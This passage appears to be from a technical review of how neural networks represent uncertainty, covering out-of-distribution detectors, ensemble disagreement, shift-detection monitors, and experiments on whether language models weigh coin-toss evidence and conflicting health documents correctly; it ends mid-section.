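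A detector can reject a picture as unfamiliar when the highest probability the network assigns to any label falls below a threshold. Across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar pictures, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones. If ten out of 1,000 pictures were unfamiliar, the detector would reject about 50 familiar pictures and about three of the unfamiliar ones.

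Li and colleagues found the same problem in text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted 95–96% of sentence pairs based on image captions and 83–88% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia. The caption result is weaker evidence of a fault, because those pairs involve the same task as the training data and the model may have judged many of them correctly.

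### Ensembles, larger models and outlier training

Li and colleagues' objection to ensembles is mainly theoretical. They argue that with unlimited training data, a Bayesian network would become certain of its weights, so its epistemic uncertainty would vanish for every input, including unfamiliar ones. Instead of an ensemble, their experiment used an approximation that takes less computation and puts a probability distribution over only the last layer's weights. The task was to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training data grew, the approximation got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of a single network.

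Li and colleagues' theoretical argument assumes that familiar data eventually determine all of the weights. The assumption fails in Young's example of the two machines, where more printouts from the first leave epistemic uncertainty about the second unchanged. The argument therefore applies to models whose epistemic uncertainty disappears once they have learned the familiar data, and doesn't rule out epistemic uncertainty as a warning signal in principle.

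Larger models do better. At the threshold described above, a medium-sized network trained only on ImageNet accepted 77% of the hardest set of unfamiliar pictures, while the largest network, trained on internet-scale data, accepted 56%. Even for the largest network, the oracle's AUROC was more than five points short of perfect, and the ordinary detectors did worse. Some of the apparent progress in other networks came from test pictures in their training data, since the best of them had first trained on a larger collection that included the "unfamiliar" pictures.

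Accuracy on familiar pictures is also a poor guide to how well a network's unfamiliar inputs can be detected. Li and colleagues found that accuracy and detection performance rose together until accuracy reached about 75%, after which detection performance varied more between networks. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tests 21 detection methods on 56 networks with the same architecture but different training, and likewise concludes that accuracy does not reliably predict detection performance.

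Outlier training teaches a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar pictures by adding unrelated pictures to its training data and penalizing it unless it gives every label the same probability on them. When Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, the network got better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar picture, but not handwritten digits, probably because digits look so different from the photographs used as outliers. Accuracy also fell by more than 10% on unusual pictures of known classes, such as blurred photographs or photographs from another source. Teaching a network to be uncertain about everything unusual can therefore make it uncertain about pictures it could have labelled correctly.

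Adding an "other" label has a similar weakness. The researchers trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly labeled bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### Why a good generative model can be a poor detector

A generative model seems better suited to the task because it estimates how probable a picture is. But by Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar are proportional to

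p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and the generative model supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single number in place of a picture. Familiar numbers follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, centered far below zero, treats larger numbers as more suspicious. Its AUROC approaches 0.92, the best possible for this problem.

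A density also depends on details that may not matter to the user. Suppose someone wants to detect horses with a model trained on pictures of cats and dogs. Half of the pictures show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of ten breeds, with all breeds of each animal equally common. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so if the model tracks breeds, it will rate an ordinary dog as far more suspicious than an ordinary cat, which doesn't help the user detect horses.

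Li and colleagues also found the problem in practice. As they made a generative model of ImageNet features fit the familiar pictures less well, it got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar ones. A modern image generator did very badly at detecting textures as unfamiliar. It had never trained on textures, but it could often reconstruct them accurately.

One remedy is to estimate both parts of the ratio. Valdenegro-Toro describes a method that trains another model on the background statistics of the data and subtracts its log-likelihood from the main model's. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend likelihood ratios as a principled method rather than just a patch for failing density models. The formula above supports their view, but the developer still has to decide what the comparison model should represent.

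### The case for detection methods

These methods work well on many benchmarks. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and then showed it pictures of clothing. The test used MC-Dropout, which averages the network's outputs over many runs, each with a random selection of units switched off. Entropy detected the clothing with an AUROC of 0.97, though some clothing still received very low uncertainty and some badly written digits received high uncertainty. *AP-OOD* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 96.4% for a feature-distance method on text summarization, without any training on outliers. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) reports that networks that output credal sets detected unfamiliar inputs better than traditional methods.

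A detector can do well on a benchmark even if its scores don't identify what is wrong with an input. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested several detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found high AUROCs for distinguishing many kinds of unfamiliar input from familiar ones, but the scores for different kinds of unfamiliar input overlapped heavily.

Defenders can also question the goal that Li and colleagues set. People who use a classifier usually want to know whether its answer is likely to be wrong, and may not care where the picture came from. For them, high uncertainty about a photograph of several objects is correct, because no single label fits it. This defense does not cover the pictures of dogs that a network confidently labeled as trucks, because those labels were wrong.

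A flawed test can also make a good detector look bad. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on scanned documents, and it scored an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, far below chance. The network had been trained on memos, and the detector's reference data included them, so the detector correctly classified them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

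Balachandran discusses Li and colleagues' argument and regards the two papers as complementary. The flaw does not account for their results. Balachandran devised a test for the flaw and ran it on 24 standard benchmark pairs. It flagged only one, which Balachandran attributes to a hard comparison rather than a leak.

With the flaw corrected, Balachandran's results partly support each side. Ordinary feature distance detected four held-out types of document with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94, which is good for classes that closely resemble the familiar ones. A classifier given labeled examples of the unfamiliar documents did better, scoring 0.96 to 0.99. The gap was much wider for online posts about Mac hardware, where every detector without labeled examples scored between 0.51 and 0.60 and the classifier with them scored 0.88. As in Li and colleagues' oracle experiment, the features contained useful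 information that the detectors could not use without labeled examples.

Outside images and text, results can be much worse. *MOOD* (2026) covers models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 test settings, every detector that worked without labeled examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance (0.5). Detectors trained on labeled examples averaged only 0.54, so in most of these settings the features probably contained little information that a detector could use.

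### The epistemic uncertainty hole

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) tested whether the epistemic uncertainty of Bayesian neural networks changes as theory suggests. They expected it to fall as the training set grew, because more data leave fewer plausible settings of the weights. They expected it to rise with the size of the network, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. They also expected it to be higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.

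The first experiment used an ensemble of ten networks trained on different amounts of CIFAR-10. As the training set grew, uncertainty on new pictures of a familiar kind rose when there were fewer than 1,000 training pictures and fell when there were more. An ideal Bayesian reasoner with a correct prior could not expect such a rise, because the pictures are independent draws from one source. With fewer than 1,000 training pictures, the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was also about the same for correct and incorrect answers, so it could not be used to identify mistakes.

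The researchers then varied the amount of data and the size of the network, using simpler networks with two hidden layers. They measured uncertainty with ensembles of ten networks and, separately, with 30 runs of MC-Dropout. On handwritten digits, larger networks had lower epistemic uncertainty, the opposite of what the researchers expected. On CIFAR-10, large networks trained on few pictures had low uncertainty, when theirs should have been the highest. Fellaji and Pennerath call this region the epistemic uncertainty hole. Larger networks were still somewhat more accurate than smaller ones given the same data, so a developer who measured only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

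To test whether the hole affects detection, they showed the CIFAR-10 networks pictures of house numbers. Large networks trained on few pictures were less uncertain about the house numbers than about familiar photographs, and the AUROC fell below 0.5. The same happened with small networks trained on many pictures, which the researchers could not explain. Detection worked well when a large network had plenty of data, as is usual for commercial image classifiers. But a developer with only a few hundred medical scans could get a classifier that is less uncertain about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones.

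The expectation that larger networks should be more uncertain is less well founded than the others, because it depends on which functions the prior favors, and a large network's prior can strongly favor simple ones. Even with such a prior, an AUROC below chance is still a failure.

### What ensemble disagreement measures

Young gives a theoretical reason to distrust disagreement among the networks in an ensemble. The disagreement depends on how the networks were trained, and two theorems show how this dependence can make it too small or otherwise the wrong size.

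In the first theorem, disagreement vanishes although epistemic uncertainty remains. In one version of the two-machine example, the second machine prints its usual digit 90% of the time, and all of the training data come from the first machine. Half the members of an ideal ensemble would then predict a 1 with 90% probability, and the other half with 10%. Their disagreement would be 0.53 bits, which equals the true epistemic uncertainty.

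Real training doesn't produce such an ensemble. Young considers networks trained on many simulated cases, where the second machine's usual digit varies from case to case. A network that always bets on one digit does badly in half of the cases, so training pushes every network toward a prediction of 50%, and their disagreement falls to zero once they all predict the same thing. In Young's experiment, the average disagreement in ensembles of eight small networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits after 3,000 times as much training. The true value was 0.53 bits throughout.

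The networks' prediction of 50% is nevertheless the best available, and its entropy of 1 bit is correct. Total entropy would show that the outcome was highly uncertain, but someone who looked at the networks' disagreement would wrongly conclude that the uncertainty was almost entirely aleatoric and that data from the second machine would not help.

Young's second theorem covers models that have more weights than training examples. Suppose a linear model has two weights, but in every training example the second input is zero. Training then never changes the second weight, which keeps its random starting value. If a new input is (1, 3), the models in the ensemble agree about the contribution of the 1 but disagree about that of the 3. In general, the variance of their predictions is

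α² ‖Px‖²

where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and Px is the part of the input in directions that the training data do not cover. For the input (1, 3), the variance is 9α². Doubling the spread of the starting weights would quadruple it, although the evidence would be exactly the same.

The correct Bayesian variance has the same form, but with τ, the standard deviation of the prior over the true weights, in place of α. The ensemble gives the right amount of uncertainty only if the developer happens to choose starting weights with that spread. Young tested the formula with ensembles of 256 models, each with 60 weights and 20 training examples. The ensembles' variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9% as α varied more than a hundredfold.

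This second result is less of a problem for detection than for interpreting the variance. Changing α multiplies the variance of every prediction by the same factor, so the ranking of inputs and the AUROC stay the same. An input further outside the training data still produces more disagreement, but the user can't read the variance as a measure of how wrong the prediction might be.

According to Young, most practical ensembles lie between the two cases because developers tune the starting weights and stop training early. The theorems do not predict how well a particular ensemble will detect unfamiliar pictures, so this has to be measured.

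### Detecting a change over many inputs

These experiments all measure a classifier's response to single inputs. The classifiers have no memory of earlier pictures, so the experiments can't show whether a system loses confidence as strange inputs accumulate. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) distinguishes between whether one observation is unusual and whether the whole stream still behaves as it did before. Checking the whole stream requires a separate monitor that remembers earlier inputs.

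One common monitor, a conformal martingale, ranks each new score against a set of reference scores. The rank gives a number p between 0 and 1, which is small if few reference scores are as unusual. If nothing has changed, every value of p is equally likely. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) compares the next step to gambling. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, at odds that would be fair if it were true. A large fortune is evidence of a change. If the monitor raises an alarm when the fortune reaches $20, the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20.

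For example, a simple betting rule multiplies the fortune by 1/(2√p) after each input. Few people would reject a single input with p = 0.16, but each one multiplies the fortune by 1.25, so 14 in a row raise it from $1 to about $23 and set off the alarm.

A very weak signal can become useful when it is averaged over many pictures. If the feature distances of dogs and of familiar pictures follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.537 means that their averages differ by only 0.13 standard deviations. This difference is almost useless for judging one picture. But if every incoming picture were a dog, a test of the average distance over about 630 pictures would detect the change 95% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If only one picture in ten were a dog, the test would need about 100 times as many pictures.

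If the monitor adds each new score to the reference set, the set gradually fills with scores from after the change. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that later inputs then look typical and the evidence weakens, so a monitor that misses a change early on may never detect it. A fixed reference set avoids this problem, but comparing every input with the same limited sample makes the ranks depend on one another, which invalidates the usual guarantee against false alarms.

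Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, restore the guarantee by calculating how likely each rank is given the earlier ones. They also prove that a reference set of fixed size limits how reliably any method can detect a change if its guarantee must hold for every possible distribution of scores. Watching the stream for longer does not remove this limit.

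An alarm does not by itself change the classifier's probabilities. The developer has to decide how to respond, for example by retraining the network or asking a person to review its answers. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a system that automates part of this response. A detector compares a sliding window of recent inputs with earlier ones. When it finds a change, it triggers a separate layer that adjusts the statistical guarantees on the classifier's output.

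## Experiments on whether language models track how much evidence they have

A language model can use earlier evidence that is still in its input, but a single probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A prediction of 50% for heads may be based on hundreds of tosses or none, and the difference appears only in how much the prediction changes after more tosses.

Suppose a reasoner starts out considering every bias equally likely, then sees k heads in n tosses. The probability of heads on the next toss is

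(k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in 2 tosses gives 2/4, and 20 heads in 40 tosses give 21/42, so the prediction is 50% in both cases. The table shows how the prediction should change after more tosses.

| New tosses | After 1 head in 2 | After 20 heads in 40 | Coin certain to be fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 60% | 51% | 50% |
| 12 heads in 16 | 70% | 57% | 50% |
| 4 heads in 16 | 30% | 43% | 50% |

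The amount of evidence also determines how much doubt contrary evidence should cause. Two heads in 2 tosses and 32 heads in 42 both give a 75% probability of heads on the next toss, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the next two tosses are tails, the first probability should fall to 50% and its entropy should rise to 1 bit. The second should fall only to 72%, with an entropy of 0.86 bits.

### How training can produce Bayesian updating

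Learning to predict the next token, as language models do, can teach a network to update like a Bayesian without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. Suppose a developer trains a network on many sequences of coin tosses, each from a new coin, with every bias equally common. Of the sequences that begin with heads, heads, tails, 60% continue with heads. The network does best by predicting 60%, which is what Bayes' rule gives. If half of the coins landed heads 20% of the time and the other half 80%, then 68% of those sequences would continue with heads, and the network would learn to predict 68% from the same three tosses.

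Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, state the general result. Training penalizes a network by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Let B be the prediction of a Bayesian who knows how the developer generates the sequences but not the details of the current one, such as the coin's bias. For any other predictor Q,

average loss of Q = average loss of B + average D(B ‖ Q)

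where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero only if Q makes the same predictions as B, so the Bayesian predictor has the lowest possible loss. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model picks up a pattern from its input while its weights stay fixed.

The result describes perfect training, which real networks may not achieve. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) tested how close small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, come to it. In one task, every sequence uses a new code that matches 20 inputs to 20 outputs. After seeing seven matches, a perfect reasoner divides its probability equally among the 13 remaining outputs. There are over two quintillion possible codes and the network trained on only 100,000, so it could not have memorized them. The network's probabilities differed from the correct ones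 by about 0.001 bits on average.

In the code task, uncertainty about the next output only falls. Another task required the network to track a hidden state that kept changing, so the correct entropy could rise as well as fall. The average divergence on that task was even smaller, about 0.0002 bits. Transformers can also look back at any earlier part of their input. When the task was to recall one of 16 earlier pairs, a transformer was always right, while an LSTM, an older type of network that compresses its input into a fixed-size memory, did no better than chance.

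Feder and Urbanke found that transformers also learn how common each kind of coin was in training. They trained one network on coins with biases of 20% and 80%, and another on coins with every possible bias. On new coins with biases of 20% and 80%, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. For the corresponding Bayesian predictors, the difference was 2.290 bits.

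### Data from outside the training family

A network that has learned to imitate a Bayesian predictor also takes on its assumptions, which may be wrong for new data. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, divide a network's error into two parts: the gap between the network and the best Bayesian predictor, and the uncertainty about the current task that remains even with that predictor. For a simplified transformer, they prove that more training data shrinks the gap, but that the gap can grow in proportion to how far new inputs depart from the training inputs.

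Feder and Urbanke measured what happens when the assumptions fail. They trained a transformer on sequences of 64 symbols, where each symbol stands for a pair of items that change independently of each other. They then scrambled the symbols so that the independence no longer held. A Bayesian who still assumes independence can never fully recover. In theory, its extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the true source should level off at 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the measured extra loss was 2.299 bits for the Bayesian and nearly the same, 2.309, for the transformer, which also failed to learn from more data.

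A model can also be too confident. Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, trained a transformer on data scattered around straight lines and then gave it data that followed a curve. Its range of predictions was too narrow, so it was confident and wrong. A transformer trained on curves gave too wide a range on straight lines. Jesson and colleagues propose a predictive check for such cases that compares real examples with ones the model generates.

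Nobody can write down the family of sequences a commercial language model trained on, so there is no exact Bayesian predictor to compare it with on ordinary text. Researchers therefore test these models on simple problems, such as coin tosses, where they can calculate the right answer.

### Coin tosses in language models

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that language models often start with a biased expectation about a coin but broadly follow Bayes' rule as they see more tosses. The tosses also influenced the models' predictions more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did.

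Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, found larger errors when they showed seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, 100 tosses one at a time. The predictions moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 50% and the larger ones often went too far toward 0 or 100%. After 25 heads in 100 tosses, for example, the formula gives 25.5%. Samanta and colleagues point out that a model's prediction for the next toss shows only the average of its belief about the bias, not how spread out that belief is or how easily more tosses would change it.

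### An experiment on content and weight

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, directly tested whether language models track how much evidence they have. (They are not the Li and colleagues who tested detectors for image classifiers.) They distinguish a belief's content, its current prediction, from its weight, how many new observations that prediction is worth. This weight is unrelated to the weights of a neural network.

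The experiment tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion weights. Each prompt described a coin whose probability of heads was fixed but unknown. The researchers then gave the model a belief about the coin in one of six ways.

| Method | What the model receives | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Every toss, in order | Number of tosses |
| Summary | The numbers of heads and tails | Number of tosses |
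| Report | A source's estimate and its past accuracy | Depends on the source |
| Instruction | An order to assume a certain probability | Unlimited |
| Steering | A record, plus an artificial change to the network's internal activity | Same as the record |
| Transplant | A short record, plus internal activity copied from the end of a long one | Same as the long record |

The researchers took the model's prediction either from the probability it gave to heads as the next token or from its answer to a question. One question asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, and another asked for the probability that the next toss would be heads. An ideal reasoner would give the same prediction with each method.

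Next, they added new tosses, usually 16, of which 25% or 75% were heads. They used a regression to separate the influence of the old evidence from that of the new:

new prediction = c + a × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads)

weight = 16 × a / S

For an ideal reasoner with 64 old tosses, a is 64/82, or 0.78, and S is 16/82, or 0.20, so the weight is 64. When the question was about the next toss, a was only 0.50 to 0.65 in the three largest models and S was 0.32 to 0.38, so the 64 old tosses were worth only 21 to 32 new ones. Because the weight depends on the ratio of a to S, a model that pulls all its answers toward 50% can still get the correct weight, as this shrinks both numbers by the same factor.

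The table shows how much 64 tosses counted as evidence in each model. The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of network weights.

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-27B | – | – | 24 | 13 |
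| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

A record of 64 tosses and a summary of them contain the same evidence, but the models treated the record as if it contained 20 to 53 tosses and the summary as if it contained 9 to 151. Larger models did no better: the weight given to the evidence was wrong by an average factor of 2.1 in the six models with up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest.

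Li and colleagues also made a comparison that needs no regression. For the six smaller models, they picked records and summaries of 64 tosses that had led to nearly the same answer about the next toss, then added the same 16 tosses to both. An ideal reasoner's prediction would be about 10 percentage points higher if 12 of the 16 were heads than if 4 were. In Gemma-3-27B the difference was 15 points after a record and 24 after a summary, while in Qwen3.8-27B it was 11 and 4, respectively. Only Qwen3-32B responded almost equally to both, with differences close to 10 points.

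A line break could change how much the new tosses counted. After a record of 64 tosses, S should have been 0.20 whether the new tosses started on a new line or continued on the same one. In the three models whose next-token probabilities could be used for this test, S was between 0.36 and 0.76 when they started on a new line and between 0 and 0.18 when they continued on the same line.

A report from a source calls for a different kind of updating. Suppose a source is right 95% of the time, and its wrong reports carry no information. If it puts the probability of heads at 75%, the prediction should start at 74%. If only 4 of the next 16 tosses are heads, the probability that the source was right falls to 1%, and the prediction should drop to 28%, which is what the 16 tosses alone support. An ideal reasoner relies on the report until the tosses clearly contradict it, and then almost ignores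 it. According to Li and colleagues, only one of the six smaller models, Qwen3-32B, both relied less on an unreliable source from the start and dropped its claim after contrary tosses. When asked about the next 100 tosses, Llama-3.1-8B did neither and kept the reported figure. When asked about the next toss, it gave the same kind of report as much weight as 54 tosses.

Changing a network's internal activity could change its prediction without making that prediction hold up against new evidence as well as one based on a real record of tosses. To steer a model, the researchers calculated the average difference in activity between records with 75% and 25% heads, then added it to the activity at the end of another record. In the two 8-billion-weight models, this shifted the prediction about as much as a real difference between records would, or more. But after 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the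 shift remained in Llama-3.1-8B and 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% when real records had caused the shift. An equally long passage about a library did not remove the shift, so the new tosses had undone it. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the steered belief lasted longer than a real one.

Copying a model's internal activity from a long record of tosses into a short one also failed to transfer the weight of the evidence. In Qwen3.8-27B, a record of 64 tosses was worth 21 tosses by the next-token measure. Copying activity from the end of such a record into a record of 8 left the short record worth only about 2.

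The weights became nearly correct when Li and colleagues let three of the models reason before answering. The models then gave both a record and a summary of 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses. They usually wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated the answer from the total. Most of the remaining errors came from miscounting. For example, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that had 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%. Counting also made the answers long, with a typical answer about a record taking about 1,900 to 11,000 tokens.

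These results matter for applications that shorten long conversations by replacing the original evidence with a summary. The summary may lead to the same answer now but make the model too quick or too slow to change it later. Since the error can go in either direction, no fixed correction would remove it. A summary that states the number of observations helps only if the model uses that number.

### Whether the models lack the evidence behind their answers

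Li and colleagues conclude that these models "hold an answer without the evidence behind it". On this view, a model keeps no running count and has to estimate the amount of evidence again from the text each time it answers. To test this, they hid the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from everything that came after the record in Llama-3.1-8B. The network had already processed the last 16 tosses with the earlier ones visible, so a running count could have survived. The record's influence on the prediction fell to 34% of its original level, and the record's weight fell to 29%. This suggests that the model needs access to the tosses themselves. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not rule out a separate store of weight, because content and weight fell together.

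The small transformers that Agarwal and colleagues and Feder and Urbanke trained can also look back at their whole input at each step, and they came very close to the correct probabilities, so looking back does not by itself cause poor estimates. The open language models seem to do worse because they extract the amount of evidence poorly when they answer without reasoning. The conclusion fits Qwen3.8-27B less well, since its steered beliefs persisted after new evidence even though no tosses in the text supported them. Most of that model's layers carry information forward in a running memory, but Li and colleagues could not tell whether this was the reason.

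The conclusion may not apply to the strongest commercial models. Li and colleagues tested three of them with a slightly different prompt, in which the models replied directly to the question. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 4 Argon treated 64 tosses as worth 58 to 64, whether they were given as a record or a summary. Claude Opus 5.5 treated them as worth 66, but users can't switch off its reasoning. GPT-6 Sol, also with reasoning off, treated a record as worth 67 to 72 tosses and a summary as worth only 39 to 49. With the same prompt, the open model Qwen3-235B treated a record as worth 16 to 18 and a summary as worth 44 to 103. Gemini's results show that a model can weigh this evidence almost correctly with its reasoning mode off, though outsiders can't see what it computes before replying.

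The task is also narrow. A coin has one unknown quantity, every toss counts equally, and two numbers summarize all the evidence. A model that counts heads correctly might still misjudge how strongly a set of medical studies or news reports supports a claim.

The experiment did not directly measure whether uncertainty rose when it should, but the weights suggest how large the errors could be. The table shows a reasoner whose old evidence was 75% heads and who then sees 4 heads in 16 tosses. One row uses the correct weight of 64, and the other two use the lowest weight found for a record and the highest for a summary.

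| Weight of old evidence | Prediction before | Prediction after | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 73% | 53% | 0.85 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 64 | 74% | 65% | 0.82 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 151 | 75% | 70% | 0.82 bits | 0.88 bits |

Uncertainty rises too much if the weight is too low, and too little if it is too high. A model could also have the correct average weight but still respond badly to contrary evidence, because the regression combines cases where the new tosses agree with the old ones and cases where they don't.

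### When old evidence should lose weight

Giving old evidence less than full weight is sometimes correct. Suppose 48 of the first 64 coin tosses are heads, but only 4 of the next 16 are. If the coin is the same throughout, the probability of heads on the next toss should be 65%. If someone swapped the coin after the first 64 tosses, only the last 16 matter, and the probability should be 28%. The new tosses are about 240 times as probable if there was a swap as if there wasn't. A reasoner who initially thought there was a 1% chance of a swap should now consider it 71% likely and give heads a probability of 39%. Li and colleagues' prompts described the coin's probability as fixed, so their models did not have this reason to discount old tosses.

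Whether a network learns to discount old evidence depends on its training. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sources that never changed, then replaced the source partway through a sequence. The transformers and the corresponding Bayesian predictor both kept updating as if nothing had changed, so outdated evidence continued to distort their predictions. Even 768 tokens after the change, the transformer's average loss was 0.350 bits per token higher than it would have been without a change.

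Training on changing sources can prevent this. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) showed that transformers and older types of network can learn to behave as if they were inferring when a hidden switch took place. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested a transformer on sequences of 30 examples that followed one linear rule and then another, with the change coming between the 10th and 20th example. The ideal method fits a rule to the data after each possible time of change, then averages the predictions, weighting each by how well that possibility explains the data. The transformer came close to this ideal without being told when the change occurred. Before the change, its errors were larger than those of a transformer that was told the time in advance, because it had to allow for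 the possibility that the rule had already changed.

Old evidence can remain useful after a change. In another version of the task, the new rule was roughly the reverse of the old one. A transformer with information about when the change would come learned to use the earlier examples to predict the new rule.

Ordinary language models also adapt to changes. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, tested small open models on a die that began to favor a different face after 50 of 100 rolls, and on numbers whose average shifted halfway through. They compared the models with a reasoner who multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by a constant γ at each step. If γ is 0.9, an observation keeps about 35% of its original weight after ten steps. The best-fitting γ was below 1 for every model, and lower for models further trained to follow instructions.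 But every sequence contained a change, so the result does not show that the models discount old evidence when nothing has changed. A reasoner who kept all the evidence until a change became apparent would probably also fit a γ below 1.

In some tasks, a single error is enough to change a model's behavior. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) compares people and language models on a task in which the correct responses changed without warning. Accuracy fell to almost zero on the first trial after a change, then recovered on the next trial to about 80% for the models and over 90% for people. This quick recovery happened only in sessions where the person or model had grasped the structure of the task. In other sessions, both people and models adapted gradually. Accuracy doesn't measure confidence, so the models may have gone from one confident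 answer to another without becoming uncertain.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, measured uncertainty directly. They gave a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion weights 1,000 random numbers with an average of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. The average then jumped to 700. The average of the model's predictions quickly moved to the new value, but their variance rose sharply and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Their entropy also rose. A reasoner unsure which average now applied would respond similarly. If they gave each average equal probability, the standard deviation of their predictions would be 224 instead of 100. The model became less certain after contrary evidence and more certain again as new evidence accumulated. However, the jump was four standard deviations, which makes it much easier to detect than a modest change in a coin's bias.

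## Experiments with conflicting evidence and opposing arguments

In the coin experiments, every toss counted equally. Documents, arguments and advice differ in quality, so a reasoner faced with conflicting sources also has to judge how far to trust each one. Conflict doesn't always call for more uncertainty. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the answer to a health question is yes, then finds one web page that says yes and another that says no. Pages of this kind are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first page multiplies the odds of yes by four and the second divides them by four, so the reader should still be 90% sure.

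| What the reader has read | Probability of "yes" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither page | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| Only the page that says yes | 97% | 0.18 bits |
| Only the page that says no | 69% | 0.89 bits |
| Both pages, in either order | 90% | 0.47 bits |

Someone who has read only the "yes" page should become less certain on finding the "no" page, but someone who read the "no" page first should become more certain on finding the "yes" page, even though their evidence now conflicts. The effect also depends on the quality of the pages. If the "no" page came from a source that is right 95% of the time, both pages together would leave the reader at 65%.

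### Documents that disagree

In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) ran a similar test on language models, using 920 yes/no health questions. Each question had two web documents, one supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion weights answered every question under five conditions. The researchers measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to "YES" and "NO" as the next token. They switched off reasoning in the two models that reason by default.

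The table shows averages over the six models. The researchers measured calibration error within groups of answers with similar confidence. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 15.1 points | 0.67 |
| Correct only | 91.6% | 5.7 points | 0.81 |
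| Incorrect only | 42.5% | 45.6 points | 0.48 |
| Correct, then incorrect | 82.5% | 8.4 points | 0.75 |
| Incorrect, then correct | 71.4% | 16.8 points | 0.65 |

Adding an incorrect document to a correct one made every model less confident, as it should. Confidence fell by an average of 4.8 percentage points with the correct document first and 6.0 with the incorrect one first. Adding a correct document in front of an incorrect one made four of the six models more certain. This is not necessarily a mistake. Those four models answered 80% to 87% of the questions correctly without any documents, so the correct document often agreed with what they had learned in training, like the "yes" page in the example above.

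The models' clearer mistake was letting the order of the documents affect their answers. Nothing in the prompt suggested that the first document was more trustworthy, so they should have given the same probability in either order. Reversing the documents changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. All six models were more accurate when the correct document came first, by 11.1 points on average. The gap was 19.3 points for Phi-4 but only 2.1 points for Qwen3.5-9B, which could be chance. A model might have learned to favor the first document because search engines usually put the best result at the top, but this habit was only harmful in this test.

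Confidence barely reflected this instability, averaging only 1.1 points lower when the incorrect document came first. Asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B gave the correct answer, "yes", with nearly 100% confidence when the correct document came first, and answered "no" with nearly 100% confidence when it came second. A user who tried both orders would have discovered the problem, because the model's two probabilities for "yes" average about 50%.

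### A false document on its own

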